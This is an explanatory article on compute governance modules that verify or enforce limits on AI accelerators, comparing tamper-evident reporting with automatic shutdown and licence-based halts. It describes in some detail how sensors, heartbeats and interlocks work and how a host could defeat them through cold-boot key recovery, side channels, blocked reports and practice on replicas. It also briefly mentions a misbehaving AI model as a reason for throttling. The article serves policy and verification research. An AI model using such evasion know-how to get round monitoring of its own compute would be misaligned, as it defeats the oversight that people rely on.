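# Shut down or report: how an AI compute governance module should respond to tampering

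## What can a governance module do when it detects tampering?

A compute governance module is a device on or beside the chips that train and run AI models, which checks whether their owner uses them as a rule or agreement allows. Such modules so far exist only in proposals, simulations and early prototypes, and there is no public record of any state relying on one. If someone breaks the module's seal, or the owner breaks a rule, the module can respond in two broad ways. A report-only response records what happened and informs the party that relies on the module, while the chips keep running. A fail-safe shutdown stops the chips automatically, before anyone has investigated. The choice between them is hardest when the chips belong to one state and the report would go to a rival state.

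### Why states would want to check each other's chips

The chips are accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. They do most of the computation in AI, and training a leading model takes thousands of them working together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Very few companies can make them: TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, three firms produce the fast memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Large clusters are also harder to hide than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick, since 10,000 top-end accelerators draw about ten megawatts around the clock. Hardware is therefore the natural place to check what a state is doing with AI.

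States would need such checks if they ever agreed to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, and supports each of them in verifying compliance independently. Neither is likely to accept the other's word. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

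Inspectors could help, but those who see enough to confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how it does it and take that knowledge home. A neutral third party could look inside and report only its conclusion, if the major powers could find one they all trusted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware in this role. Its design, called flexHEG, is the most fully developed governance module in the literature.

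In a flexHEG, each accelerator goes into a tamper-proof box, the secure enclosure, with its memory and a small supervising chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It can then sign a limited statement about the work, called an attestation. For example, it can attest that a certain model took less than a given amount of computation to train and leave out everything else. The host, the state or company that owns and runs the accelerators, gives the attestation to the verifier, the party that wants evidence of compliance.

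As an option, the guarantee processor can also enforce a ruleset by refusing work that breaks it. The ruleset changes only when the approvers, a group of states in most versions, sign an update. Updates might be due every three months, and a device that missed one would stop working.

David Dalrymple, who first developed the idea, imagined a device that would enforce agreed rules by itself and never send any information to an authority. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, thought this was probably not achievable in early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and states might see a binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. They now treat verification without any enforcement as a major alternative.

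### Built into the chip, or attached to it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes flexHEGs as modules that makers could integrate into the chip or attach as a separate device. Integration can make tampering harder. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny circuits across each accelerator. Each circuit would block its own part of the chip unless it had recently received permission. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. But the chip's designer would have to add the circuits, and a rival state would have to trust that the designer added nothing else.

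That belief would be hard to establish. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that commercial chip firms rush their products to market and that buyers are poorly placed to judge their security. They also cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A weakness in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot.

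They sketch several ways for rivals to build a module that both could accept:

- The two sides design it together from scratch, and each has to justify every design choice to the other.
- Each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor, and the device locks down if the outputs disagree. One bloc's enclosure sits inside the other's.
- Each bloc builds the enclosure that goes around the other's accelerators, since it has every reason to make that box hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend the swap to the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw there that restricts the rival's chips.

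A separate module could also be deployed sooner than integrated hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI. A separate module could be retrofitted to existing machines, including those in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate the module from the accelerator, so security depends more on the enclosure.

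Cankaya and colleagues take this distrust further by avoiding any processor that both sides must trust. Their device sits where the data centre connects to the outside world. It computes short digital fingerprints of all the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, over an optical fibre that the host can monitor through a passive splitter. The verifier can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. The device gathers evidence but is not designed to halt accelerators.

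### What sets the module off

The simplest trigger is a broken seal, which sensors in the enclosure detect. The reading shows fairly reliably that something has happened to the enclosure, but it is weak evidence of who was responsible, since a technician sent by the host, a saboteur, or a clumsy repair could all produce the same reading. In the flexHEG design, the sensors and their response are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

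A detected breach of the rules points more clearly to a culprit, since the host or one of its customers chose the work, but it can be unclear whether a breach occurred. The module can count operations with simple arithmetic, but it can't judge their purpose that way. As Petrie and colleagues note, a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same to the chip whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Many checks fall between these two in difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a host that disguises its workload.

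Loss of contact is the weakest evidence of wrongdoing, but a verifier can hardly ignore it because the host controls the cables. A heartbeat is a signed "all OK" message that the module sends regularly, and the verifier treats its absence as an alarm. The module can also be sent an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, and the accelerator stops unless a new one arrives. Because a host could block a command to stop, Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring permission as the only reliable remote off-switch.

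But a licence may fail to arrive because the host has hidden the chip, a storm has cut the connection, or an approver has refused to sign. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection or send the codes by satellite or on a physical drive. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies the same principle to location, proposing that governments could require new chips to securely attest to their location in order to function. Under that rule, a chip that couldn't prove its location would stop working even if nobody had moved it.

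Such strictness may help in a scenario Aarne and Petrie describe, where a government lets some of its chips "go missing" in a way it can plausibly deny. If the approvers can show they have issued no licences for the missing chips, a rival has less reason to fear their use.

### The range of responses

Nothing obliges a designer to answer a cut cable as if it were a burglary. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are these:

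1. A local log. The module writes the event into protected memory and an inspector reads it on the next visit. The accelerators keep running, and until that visit the verifier learns nothing.
2. An alarm to the verifier. The module sends a signed message, or its heartbeat stops, and the verifier starts an investigation.
3. Loss of valid attestation. The module erases the private key with which it signs. The accelerators can still compute, but the host can no longer prove anything about what they do.
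4. Throttling. The accelerators slow down. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and cut the resources of its memory system one at a time. Reducing a resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.
5. A reversible halt. In Petrie's embedded design each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with every valid licence and falls by one with every operation. At zero the circuit blocks its part of the chip, and a new licence starts it again.
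6. Permanent disablement. The module destroys the accelerator or something it cannot run without, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. No later signature can undo this.

The boundary between reporting and halting is blurry. In the flexHEG design, the standard response to a broken enclosure is loss of attestation, which serves as a report. But the same response also wipes every secret on the accelerator, so a job in progress may be lost along with the attestation key. Throttling can also amount to a halt. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which an accelerator whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its performance, so a one-month training run would take more than eight years.

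A designer can also make a halt partial. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset that applies when a licence lapses and always allows some computing, such as work on small clusters or with models the authorities have already approved as safe.

The mild responses are also closer to deployment. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, while hardware off-switches and flexHEG attestations still need research and lack working prototypes. The throttling results come only from simulation.

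### Is a stopped machine a safe one?

Engineers who call a device "fail-safe" assume that someone has decided which danger matters more. A lift's brakes clamp when it loses power because a stationary lift is less dangerous than a moving one. The choice is less simple for electric door locks. A "fail-safe" lock opens when the power goes out so that people can leave, while a lock that stays shut is called "fail-secure".

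Stopping the accelerator is plainly the safe choice for a verifier who fears a forbidden training run, but the host may disagree if the same machines help to run a hospital or a power grid. Ma and colleagues consider a complete shutdown too drastic because it also stops harmless work on the same system and creates a single point of failure. They have a misbehaving AI model in mind more than a cheating state, but the objection applies to both. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, treat shutting down a whole facility as the dependable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. Their view rests on technical grounds and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

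### Where the proposals stand

Petrie and Aarne think the response should depend on the module's purpose. If the verifier only wants to know how the host has used its accelerators, they think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, since interference would leave a trace that someone could find later. If the host needs to make binding commitments about future use, they think the enclosure should be tamper-responsive and permanently disable the accelerator. Otherwise, the host could break the module and keep using the accelerator.

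Ansari leans towards relying on evidence of tampering, even against the strongest adversaries. This approach follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards aim to make cheating detectable and which cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

Other proposals are more willing to use a kill switch. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight and find kill switches in four: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a survey of verification mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart. That count excludes expiring firmware licences, which the comparison lists separately. Two of the other four proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and a study by Harack and colleagues, include such licences. An accelerator without a valid licence slows down or stops, so six of the eight proposals contain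 some means of halting hardware. Only those by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues have neither.

However, a kill switch in this comparison need not be automatic or connected to a broken seal. An official might operate it after weeks of deliberation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, leaving open what should happen next and what would make that response deter anyone.

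## How does the hardware sense tampering, and how does it then report or halt?

For decades, banks have kept the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which are small computers in strong metal cases. Banks cannot fully trust the engineers who service these modules. In early models, the power supply to the key memory therefore ran through switches under the lid, so opening the case cut the power and erased the keys. A governance module needs a similar chain from sensor to response, but its response must either alert a verifier, who may be in another country, or stop an accelerator from working.

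### Sensing a breach

A lid switch can't detect someone cutting through the side of the case. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how manufacturers tried to detect this kind of attack. In the mid-1980s, IBM wound fine wire around a device and set it in epoxy, so that drilling would break the wire and erase the keys. A patient attacker could still wear away the epoxy without breaking the wire. IBM's later 4758 module had four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a plastic sheet, with a chemically similar filling that made the conductors hard even to find.

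Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a sensing circuit can measure such a conductor continuously. The circuit can measure the resistance of a mesh, which rises if someone cuts a track and falls if someone bridges two tracks. Or it can measure capacitance, the amount of charge a conductor stores at a given voltage. Capacitance also depends on nearby objects, so it may change before anything breaks.

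Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure as well as its walls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a transmitter that broadcasts radio waves inside the box and a receiver that records how they reflect. A hole or a foreign object would probably change the reflections. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite had been tested only against metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect plastic or glass tools.

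Some attacks don't break through the module's walls. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and cold prolongs this to several seconds below about −20°C and to minutes at liquid nitrogen temperature. An attacker who chilled a module before cutting its power might recover keys that it should have lost. A brief disturbance in the voltage can also make a processor skip a security check. The better security modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms, and Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for lasers, voltage disturbances and rapid changes in temperature. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part. However, each extra sensor can also go off by mistake.

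A battery can keep the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering them even during shipping. The designer has to decide what the module should do when the battery runs low. If the module does nothing, an attacker can wait until the sensors lose power. But if it treats a flat battery as tampering, a spare left uncharged in a warehouse may disable itself.

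### A key that depends on the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a module even when it has no power. Manufacturing leaves small differences between enclosures, which a circuit can measure and turn into a cryptographic key. The module derives the same key again at each start by measuring its enclosure, so it doesn't store the key while it is off. If someone has drilled through the wall in the meantime, the measurements differ, the module can't recover the key, and whatever the key encrypted stays unreadable.

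Petrie and Aarne estimate, however, that deriving the key from a PUF might take seconds, while active sensing responds in closer to a millisecond. A PUF alone could therefore react too late to an attack on a running machine. O'Gara and colleagues propose a single circuit that derives the key at start-up, then monitors continuously and deletes the key if anything changes.

Losing the key is enough for a report-only response, since a damaged module can no longer sign anything. To halt the accelerator, the key must also protect something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware (the low-level software that operates the device) or its calibration settings. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

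### Getting a report past the host

Ordinary cryptography makes reports hard to forge. The module signs each one with a private key that never leaves the enclosure, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. A host could still record a genuine report and resend it later, so each report must contain something new, such as a running count or a random number that the verifier has just supplied. The module can also keep signed entries in a local log, and Petrie and Aarne want enough memory to hold several months of them.

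The host owns the building, so it is hard to stop it from blocking a report. It could cut the cable before breaking the seal, and the alarm would never get out. A heartbeat, which is a signed "all OK" message sent at regular intervals, avoids this problem because a breach erases the key the module needs to sign the next one. If the host blocks the heartbeats, the messages stop arriving, just as they would after a breach. Petrie and Aarne propose investigating every accelerator that misses its message.

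If a module's heartbeats stop, the verifier can infer that the module has lost its key, its power or its connection, but not which. Context can narrow this down. If a whole hall goes silent at once, a power cut is a likely explanation, whereas one silent accelerator in a rack that is otherwise still reporting points to a fault or to tampering. When contact returns, a module that still has its key can sign its log for the missing period and show that the enclosure stayed shut. If the key is gone, someone has to inspect the module in person.

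With hourly heartbeats, an accelerator can run for up to an hour after a breach before the verifier detects it, and then for as long as the investigation takes. A heartbeat proves only that the module is intact, so if a host could remove the accelerator without disturbing the module, the heartbeats would continue. The enclosure therefore has to surround both the module and the accelerator.

The host also worries that a channel for reports could carry its secrets. In the fingerprinting gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the host can check everything that goes to the verifier, and optical isolators block anything from travelling back along the verifier's branch. Both sides can timestamp what they receive. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before either reveals its own, so neither can choose the result and hide a message in it.

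A fingerprint of a very short text can reveal that text, because the verifier can try likely texts until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a month of guessing on a specialised chip could uncover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words), so the device should fingerprint longer stretches. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the researchers put the upper limit at 200 petabytes of fingerprints a year, plus 1,260 petabytes of original data that the host would have to keep. Disks for the host's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

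These records would help the verifier find out what the accelerators were doing before an alarm. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, describes a system that checks random samples of records the host has already committed to. The evidence can show which hardware performed each pass of data through a model, and when.

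The host could still try to send data around the monitored cables. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), MIRI surveys the possible routes, including radio, sound, power lines and cooling water. It concludes that a verifier can tolerate a small leak, because copying out a 70-billion-parameter model at five kilobits per second would take more than three years. MIRI expects that enclosures, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections could hold leaks to about that rate for under 1% of the cluster's cost, but this estimate comes from three weeks of research, not a trial.

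Inspectors don't have to check every device. If a fraction *p* of the devices has been altered and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% are altered, 300 checks give a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered device, which is doubtful if a state altered it.

Cameras could provide a second source of evidence when a heartbeat stops. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation from single processors to a whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

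### Destroying what the accelerator needs

A module that erases only its own signing key leaves the accelerator free to compute. To disable the accelerator for good, the response must destroy something essential before the attacker can interrupt it. Petrie and Aarne and O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways of doing this:

| Method | How it stops the accelerator | Who could add it |
|---|---|---|
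| Key erasure | The accelerator can no longer start, because it cannot decrypt its firmware or settings | Probably needs the chipmaker, who controls the firmware |
| Capacitor discharge | Stored charge sends a damaging voltage through critical circuits | Others could retrofit it, since the main chip stays the same |
| Antifuses | A high voltage creates permanent connections throughout the chip, which then no longer has the configuration it needs | Only the chipmaker |
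| Nanothermite | A thin reactive layer burns and destroys components with heat | Experimental; the layer has to sit on the chip's surface |

Key erasure has the longest track record, since commercial security modules already do it. It is the only one of the four that someone could in principle undo, by loading a new key and a fresh copy of the firmware. Being able to undo it makes recovery from a false alarm easier but weakens the response to a real attack.

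The physical methods depend on energy stored inside the enclosure, because an attacker would cut the external power first. Capacitors look like the most practical choice for a module that rivals themselves build and attach. Antifuses would be harder to defeat because millions of them could be spread across the chip, but the chip's designer would have to make the chip's normal operation depend on them.

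*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a hardware developer's talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, reports eight trials of physical destruction, with an older Nvidia P100 as the test accelerator. Four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. In the other three, the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The talk presents the approach as ready for immediate use in secure settings, but leaves connecting it to tamper sensors and certifying a safe container to future work. The trials show that a small charge can destroy such a chip if the arrangement is right, but not that a module could do so reliably, at the right moment, in a room full of other machines.

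### What an attached module can stop

A module can also stop an accelerator without damaging it, by withholding something it needs. Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a component on the accelerator's main data path. If all data and instructions have to pass through the interlock, it can stop the accelerator by blocking them, and start it again later.

An interlock controls only the traffic that passes through it, so its position matters. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators over a link called NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. A retrofit is most practical on this last, slowest connection. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because manufacturers other than Nvidia can make one.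 Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

From there, a module could halt a training run that spans many servers, because the servers have to keep exchanging results. It could not halt a workload that fits behind the network controller and uses data already loaded. Such a workload may be large, because an NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators through NVLink. To control these workloads as well, the module would have to sit on the NVLink connections or closer to the chip, where it must handle far more data and designers have less space.

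Encryption makes an interlock harder to bypass. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the module encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure and shares the key only with approved accelerators, so a host that ran an extra cable around the module couldn't read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 11% for the memory.

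A device at the edge of the data centre has even less control over the accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. The gateway would hinder a host who wants to offer a forbidden model to customers, but it would do less against one who is willing to train the model now and find a way to move it later.

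Cutting the power would stop everything, including work the module can't see. But the host controls the electricity supply and could connect the machines to another source, so a power switch needs a reporting system to back it up. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which the hardware is powered off when other checks give no assurance, and someone then continuously verifies that it stays off.

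Some modules can monitor an accelerator but cannot stop anything, because the accelerator's data doesn't flow through them. A board in a spare slot might read the accelerator's memory, and a replacement for the server's management module could measure its power use. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may also find it easier to feed false readings to a component off the main data path.

### Stopping when permission runs out

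Petrie's embedded off-switch, which he published in September 2025, avoids the problem of position because its thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, sit inside the chip. It has no tamper sensor. Each block controls some simple but essential function, for instance whether a packet of data goes left or right, and works through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
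2. The host collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, over a network or on a physical drive.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

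The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be about one in 10²⁵. The public key is not secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it from the chip.

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, or 0.5%.

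In this design, the accelerator halts by default, so nobody has to detect a violation or send an "off" signal. If the authoriser stops issuing licences, the accelerator runs until its allowance is gone. Restarting it doesn't help, because that resets the allowance to zero. But an honest host's accelerator would also halt if the authoriser refused to sign.

Petrie and Aarne point out that because the allowance counts operations rather than days, a host could leave accelerators idle and secretly save their permitted use for later. They suggest requiring usage reports, or using a secure clock so that licences expire on a set date. In their version, a licence can also specify the oldest set of rules the module may run, so a host that refuses an update eventually loses the use of its accelerators.

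Petrie's main design requires sending nonces out of the data centre as well as bringing licences in. He puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, which might worry the operator of a data centre with no outside connection. An earlier licensing scheme described by O'Gara and colleagues needs no outgoing message. Each licence names one device and carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. Licences could then arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. But the chip needs secure memory that keeps the last number when the power is off.

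Some commercial products already use licences to limit what customers can do. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain features of a processor, but Intel did not build it to withstand a government. Petrie's embedded off-switch, which is still only a design on paper, is meant mainly to defeat a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion and no state behind it. He treats an openly hostile state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious target.

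### What certified security modules can teach

The closest thing to a track record for tamper response comes from the security modules that banks and governments use. FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, ranks them on four levels. At the highest level, a module has to detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure and immediately erase its unprotected keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public case in which anyone had broken one.

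IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the top level, under the original version of the standard. *Tamper Resistance* describes five years in which its author and students attacked the module without finding a way through the hardware. They did find a way around it, because the module's banking software leaked PINs or keys when given certain sequences of ordinary commands. Much of the weakness came from old functions that the module still had to support for its customers. A governance module that accepts updates, licences and requests for attestations would have to defend against similar attacks, which even a perfect enclosure would not stop.

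The certified response is also milder than a halt, because a security module erases its own keys, and the bank can reload them from copies in a safe once an engineer has fixed the fault. Certification shows that a small device can detect an intrusion and erase its keys, but it provides no evidence about disabling a separate processor that costs far more and has no backup copy.

The owner's motives differ too. A bank wants its module to resist attack, whereas the host of a governance module may be the attacker and can work undisturbed for months. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot say how much this would cost per device. The cost matters because a state breaking an agreement might have to open thousands of devices.

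Heat is perhaps the most obvious difference between AI accelerators and the smart cards and other low-power chips that much of the research on tamper protection covers. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure around it has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest two options for development. One is to pass air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path and to monitor the foam's shape by radio. The other, for liquid cooling, is a sealed loop inside the enclosure that transfers heat to a second loop at the wall.

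Servicing may be a harder problem. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the main difficulty for early security modules was the maintenance engineer, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers responded by putting batteries and other replaceable parts outside the sealed core. But in an accelerator, the expensive parts that fail are the ones the enclosure has to protect. A sealed rack could include spare accelerators to keep working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit the NVL72, but they expect more trouble with Google's chips, which form a grid where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

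AI companies want to protect their models from theft, so their demand may help pay for better enclosures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI machines, and in a recruitment post, jonathan h sought engineers to design and prototype the sensing layers. An early flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use but does not seal or disable it.

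Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators in two to ten person-years, for deployment within one to three years. The adapted methods would be enough for a report-only module whose verifier can send inspectors. They would treat an enclosure that can respond to an openly hostile state as a separate project, and they suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether it can work.

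## Does automatic shutdown prevent and deter cheating better than a report?

An enclosure that can disable accelerators is harder to build than one that only shows that someone has opened it, so it should achieve something that a report can't. Shutdown and reporting detect the same cheating because they rely on the same sensors and workload checks, and a host that evades those triggers neither response. The two differ only in what happens after detection, so any advantage of shutdown has to come from that stage.

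### What a host can promise

A reporting module can prove what its host has done up to the last signed message, but it can't guarantee what the host will do afterward. Petrie and colleagues point out that rules enforced in hardware stop a violation directly, while verification depends on someone identifying the violator and on penalties that deter violations.

When North Korea broke with nuclear inspection, the reporting worked but the outcome was still bad. In December 2002 its officials removed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals at the Yongbyon nuclear site, obstructed the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The agency knew within days, which is what tamper-evident seals are for. But North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

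A state may not have to cheat, since most treaties let their members leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement whose members cannot halt each other's AI development, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data-centre facility so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave a member bound while an outsider caught up.

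With report-only hardware, such a notice period is just another promise. A host could announce its departure in the morning and start the forbidden training run in the afternoon. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, the binding commitment, in which the host loads rules that it cannot itself revoke for a fixed time, and the module proves this to the other parties. Everyone renews well before the old commitment expires, so a missed renewal is a warning. If commitments lasted five months and were renewed every month, a departing host would remain bound for four months after the first renewal it missed. The hardware would then enforce Finke's notice period.

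Even so, the commitment covers only accelerators that have a working module. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing new ones without modules, though its rivals would have time to react. Older chips may be a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's AI accelerators. It traced most of the rest to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A government could train a forbidden model on hidden chips without tampering with the monitored ones, so neither shutdown nor reporting would be triggered.

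A shutdown also can't undo finished work. A trained model is a file, and once the host has copied it elsewhere, stopping the accelerators that produced it achieves little. The shutdown has to come while the violation is still under way to prevent anything.

### Whether a report arrives in time

A report can prevent harm if the verifier detects the violation, works out who is responsible and makes an effective response, all before the violation has done its damage:

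*time to detect + time to attribute + time to respond < time to do harm*

An automatic halt removes almost all of the time needed to establish what happened and act on it. How much that matters depends on how long the forbidden training run takes. Suppose the run takes 90 days, an hourly heartbeat reveals the breach, inspectors need two weeks to establish what happened, and governments need another month to act. Without an automatic halt, the response arrives about halfway through the run. That may be early enough, provided the response can stop the run.

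Large AI projects run long enough to leave time for a response to tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. At that scale, it hardly matters that a shutdown takes seconds while an alarm may take an hour. A shutdown saves time because it stops the work during the weeks of investigation and diplomacy that would follow an alarm.

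Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar comparison for decades. For each type of nuclear material, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* sets these estimates beside goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that material has gone missing:

| Missing material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
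|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the detection goal is already longer than the conversion time. After detection, the agency's board must still judge the evidence and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where governments argue about what to do. So the best-established system of reporting discourages states from trying to make a bomb because they will probably be found out soon, but it doesn't guarantee that a determined state will be stopped.

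Ansari recommends the IAEA's approach for AI hardware but notes several ways the comparison fails. Nuclear material emits radiation that border detectors can pick up, while chips emit no such radiation. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied without the physical limits that apply to plutonium. Late detection is therefore more harmful for AI. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium after six months can still lock it up, but nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a model.

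The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force, which does not happen with plutonium. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed after honoring the pause for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The time shrinks because both countries keep installing computers during the pause, and in Gan's example their computing capacity doubles every six months.

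An inspection system that aimed to find cheating within a year would therefore be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow later. In Gan's example, a follower breaks the pause after 12 months. A report ten months later would meet the one-year standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little, but any steady growth in computing power would shorten the catch-up time as the pause went on.

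Some violations take only minutes. Suppose an agreement confines a powerful model to a particular set of accelerators. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under two minutes. No group of officials could respond to a report in that time. An automatic response could, but it wouldn't have to disable the accelerators. If the model leaves the enclosure only in encrypted form, the module can protect it by erasing the keys.

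### Deterring a host that wants to stay hidden

Deterrence asks less of the hardware than prevention does, because the host only has to expect that cheating won't pay. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied this kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary will break the rules if it thinks it can get away with it, but wants to avoid being caught. MIRI applies the idea to rival states and gives the condition under which such an opponent is deterred:

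*probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating*

If a host would gain 10 units from cheating and lose 50 if exposed, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. Exposure becomes more likely if the host has to stay hidden many times. If a secret project needs 50 separate jobs and each has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one gives the project away is 92%. MIRI argues that this makes a covert adversary far cheaper to defend against than an openly malicious one, which can keep trying after it fails.

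However, the chances of detecting cheating on each job are probably not independent. MIRI also points out that a state can build a replica of the monitored system and practise on it in secret. A method that has worked on the replica a hundred times will probably work on each of the 50 jobs, so the verifier has closer to one chance of catching it than 50.

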